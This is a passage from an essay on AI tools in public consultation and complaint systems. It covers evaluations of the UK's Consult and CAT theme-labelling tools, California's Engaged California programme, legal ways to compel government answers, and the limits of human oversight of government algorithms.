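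*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the software's labels and left them unchanged for 60 percent of responses. Their corrections barely altered the ranking of themes. But reviewers marked responses as containing an "other" theme 793 times, while Consult did so 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "other", they also removed Consult's label "no reason given", because people had given a reason that wasn't on the list.

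Reviewers later said that most of these missing themes had appeared in a longer list, which Consult had then condensed. Keeping more of that list would therefore be an easy improvement, as would reading the affected responses. Reviewers spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, and at that speed an official could read all 200 warnings about the bus depot in under an hour and a half.

A larger test covered the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other, and that it performed equally well for disabled and non-disabled people.

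These tests use the same kind of score as the test of chatbots on gov.uk questions, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The score falls when the software adds a label the reviewer rejects or misses one the reviewer wants.

| Consultation | What the evaluators compared | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Consult) | The tool's labels and the same labels after a reviewer corrected them | 0.76 |
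| Disability benefits (Consult) | The tool's labels and the same labels after a reviewer corrected them | 0.82 |
| Disability benefits (Consult) | Two reviewers' separate corrections of the tool's labels | 0.71 |
| Transport questions (CAT), live test | The tool's labels and the same labels after researchers corrected them | 0.93 |
| Survey questions (CAT), blind test | The tool's labels and labels that people chose without seeing them | 0.75 |

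The comparison between reviewers is less impressive than it looks, because both started from Consult's labels. When two people separately edit the same draft, each edited version is usually closer to the draft than to the other version. Reviewers may also accept a plausible label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

The Department for Transport avoided this problem in a blind test of its own tool, CAT, in which people and software worked separately. CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified (75 percent), but only 57 percent on its worst question. Only half of the themes CAT proposed matched one that people had identified. The others may have been points that people had missed or thought minor, or CAT may have invented them.

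Neither tool has strong evidence on rare themes. The Incubator for AI left themes below 5 percent out of its ranking test for disability benefits, because a tiny change in their numbers could move them several places. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the test can't show how the tool handles a hazard mentioned by 2 percent. Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of responses, roughly 3,200, as "none of the above", meaning they made a point that no theme covered.

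CAT has a separate step that looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. It also records why it created each theme. In live tests, people kept most of the golden insights CAT proposed. The blind test covered only main themes, so the number of rare points CAT misses is still uncertain.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides broader evidence that summaries favour common views. It tests 18 language models on 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI had changed their lives. People who thought their view differed from the majority's were represented less well in the summaries, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For randomly chosen groups, the gap was 0.002 at most. The bias is small, and the scores came from a model whose ratings matched people's only moderately well, but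 it appeared in nearly every comparison.

#### Choosing comments instead of rewriting them

A government can also present a selection of real comments instead of a written summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines rules for choosing comments so that each represents a fair share of the participants. This avoids the risk that a model will misstate what someone wrote, but a short selection can still leave out small groups. If seven comments were chosen from 10,000 submissions, each would represent about 1,400 people. The selection would need 50 comments to entitle a group of 200 to one of them.

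California's state government consults residents through an online programme called Engaged California. After the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, residents submitted 1,289 comments. Experts used generative AI to turn these into 19 policy options, which residents discussed and voted on. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* lists the five resulting priorities, led by burying power lines, and describes what officials are doing about each.

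Readers can trace part of this process in Engaged California's *Agenda setting for LA wildfires recovery*, which has charts where each dot is one resident's comment. But according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, the team also tried different prompts and focused on answers that came up often. That makes the result depend less on how someone phrased a prompt, but also makes it easier to miss something only a few people noticed.

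One of the official responses can't have been caused by residents' votes, because California's governor signed the order to speed up the burying of power lines in March 2025, the month the consultation began. In *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, Weinberg (2025) praises the project but asks for clearer feedback on how officials used the comments, and for independent evaluation. Weinberg's institution, the Carnegie Endowment, was a partner in the project.

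The programme's second consultation handled rare points better. It asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments. The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the team had planned to rank the most popular solutions, but the comments were too detailed to count that way. Instead, the team used a model to label every comment with themes and let readers browse them all. When the model couldn't classify a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 possible subthemes. Staff found this by comparing its labels with their own, then improved the instructions and labelled the remaining difficult comments by hand. They also kept the prompts so that others could audit the work.

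Traceability takes staff time. At the Department for Transport, checking a list of themes took one to five hours per 100 responses read, although the department expects CAT to save 50 to 70 percent of the time and cost of a medium-sized consultation. Traceability can also endanger respondents where a government punishes critics. The summary should link to the original responses, and the writers' names should be stored separately or never collected.

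### Let an outside body compel an answer

A ministry can adopt all the design choices described so far and still stop following its own rules when they become inconvenient. Jonathan Fox's *Social Accountability* (2015) addresses this problem by reviewing efforts to improve public services by informing citizens and inviting them to complain. Projects that gave people information and hoped they would press officials to improve had mixed results. Results were more promising when projects both helped citizens act together and strengthened the government's capacity to respond. Fox argues that citizens' "voice" needs "teeth", which include penalties for officials who ignore it.

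*When Does ICT-Enabled Citizen Voice Lead to Government Responsiveness?* (Peixoto and Fox, 2016) reviewed 23 digital feedback platforms, mostly in developing countries. It concluded that the platforms had made senior officials more able to respond, but most had not made them more willing. The review distinguishes upward accountability, in which complaints help managers supervise their staff and act if they choose, from downward accountability, in which public pressure leaves officials less choice about whether to respond. Beijing's hotline is a strong form of upward accountability.

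An outside body such as an ombudsman, an information commissioner or a court can press an automated government to respond when other pressure is lacking. It needs access to the case files and the software's records, a deadline for replies, and a penalty for officials who miss it. In 2017 the Dutch tax authority ignored the national ombudsman's recommendation to compensate families, and the ombudsman could not force it to comply.

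A small experiment in Delhi suggests that the legal power to demand an answer can help people with little influence. *Is Transparency an Effective Anti-corruption Strategy?* (Peisakhin and Pinto, 2010) follows slum residents who applied for ration cards. Some also used India's freedom of information law to ask what had happened to their applications. An independent commission can personally fine officials who fail to answer such requests in time. These residents got their cards almost as quickly as people who paid a bribe, and much sooner than people who simply applied. The law required only an answer, but officials apparently found it easier to issue the card than to explain the delay.

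But the power to compel an answer has limits. When an MP in Singapore asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI, the ministry had to reply but gave no number. Nor can an ombudsman decide whether a city should build a requested subway station, and it shouldn't be able to, because somebody has to weigh that request against all the others.

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* acknowledges that no digital tool can fix a missing connection between consultations and decisions. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt the view expressed in a public consultation.

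In 2026 the OECD also recommended that governments disclose when they use AI in consultations, train officials to question its output, and never treat simulated citizens as a substitute for real ones. This advice is sensible but not binding, and its list of safeguards doesn't specify who should enforce them. Most of the projects it draws on are also new. Of 50 uses of AI in public participation that the OECD examined, 32 were pilots or one-off initiatives.

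### What would rulers accept?

A government without competitive elections may adopt some of these choices even without pressure from citizens, because they help leaders control the officials below them. Such governments answer complaints mainly for the same reason. Other choices would limit the leaders themselves.

| Design choice | What leaders gain | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent call-backs | They learn which offices send hollow replies | An auditor contradicts the official success rate |
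| Separate classification and closing | Local offices can't hide cases from them | Little, unless the complaint concerns their own office |
| Published refusals | The public helps them watch local officials | People with the same grievance find one another |
| Overruling, reasons and appeal | They can correct embarrassing mistakes | A court rejects the rule as well as the decision |
| Offline routes | They hear from people who don't use apps | Mainly the expense |
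| Anonymous routes | They receive tips about corrupt subordinates | They can't trace their critics |
| Traceable summaries | Their staff can't filter out bad news | The public sees what they chose to ignore |
| Outside power to compel answers | They may earn a reputation for fairness | They have to justify their own decisions |

Government practice so far broadly fits this division. Beijing phones residents and no longer lets local offices assign cases, and both steps strengthen the city's leaders. Since 1990 Chinese citizens have been able to sue over individual official decisions, but the courts can't strike down national laws and regulations. The UAE exempts government bodies from people's right to object to automated decisions, while Singapore, where elections are contested, lets opposition MPs question ministers in public.

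A ruler may also keep a useful safeguard but restrict who sees the results. China's leaders would benefit from summaries linked to the original complaints, since Ceaușescu's fate shows what can happen to a ruler who hears only good news. But they can keep the public from following those links. An auditor's report on complaints falsely marked as closed can go to the mayor and nobody else. These arrangements would still help a tenant whose local office ignores a leaking roof, but not someone complaining about the mayor's own demolition policy.

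Rulers sometimes accept real limits on their power when they need the trust of people who could leave. Dubai gave its financial centre separate English-language courts, with judges from several common-law countries, because foreign investors wanted an impartial place to settle disputes. Those courts handle civil and commercial cases, so they offer little to a resident with a complaint about a ministry. A similar bargain for citizens seems most likely where the government needs something from them that it can't get by force, such as honest information. If, as Distelhorst and Hou argue, people stop writing to officials when nobody helps them, a ruler who wants that information has some reason to make the channel credible.

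### Safeguards that exist only on paper

A government under pressure to protect citizens may adopt symbolic safeguards that do little to protect them. For example, it can appoint an official to overrule the software but allow only 20 seconds per case, or offer an "anonymous" form that requires users to log in. Such safeguards can be worse than none, because they let a minister tell critics that the problem is solved.

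*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on the most popular safeguard, human oversight. The evidence suggests that people are generally poor at the oversight these policies expect. They often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and sometimes overrule it when it is right. Ben Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and shift blame to the official at the end of the process. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before adopting the software.

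This is a strong argument against relying on an official to approve every recommendation. It is a weaker argument against appeals, because a person who contests a decision can give the reviewer new information, such as a payslip or a hospital letter. A reviewer with time to read that letter is more likely to find an error than one checking thousands of ordinary cases.

Some measures of activity can mislead. A ministry might report that officials reviewed every automated refusal, though they changed none of them. The review may be symbolic, or the software may make few mistakes. An auditor can find out which by placing 100 decisions known to be wrong in the reviewers' queue and counting how many they correct. If they caught only five, the ministry would need to give them more time, better information or more authority before anyone could rely on their approval. The auditor could test complaint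 offices similarly, by reporting real faults in streets and public buildings and returning later to see which offices closed the case without repairing anything.
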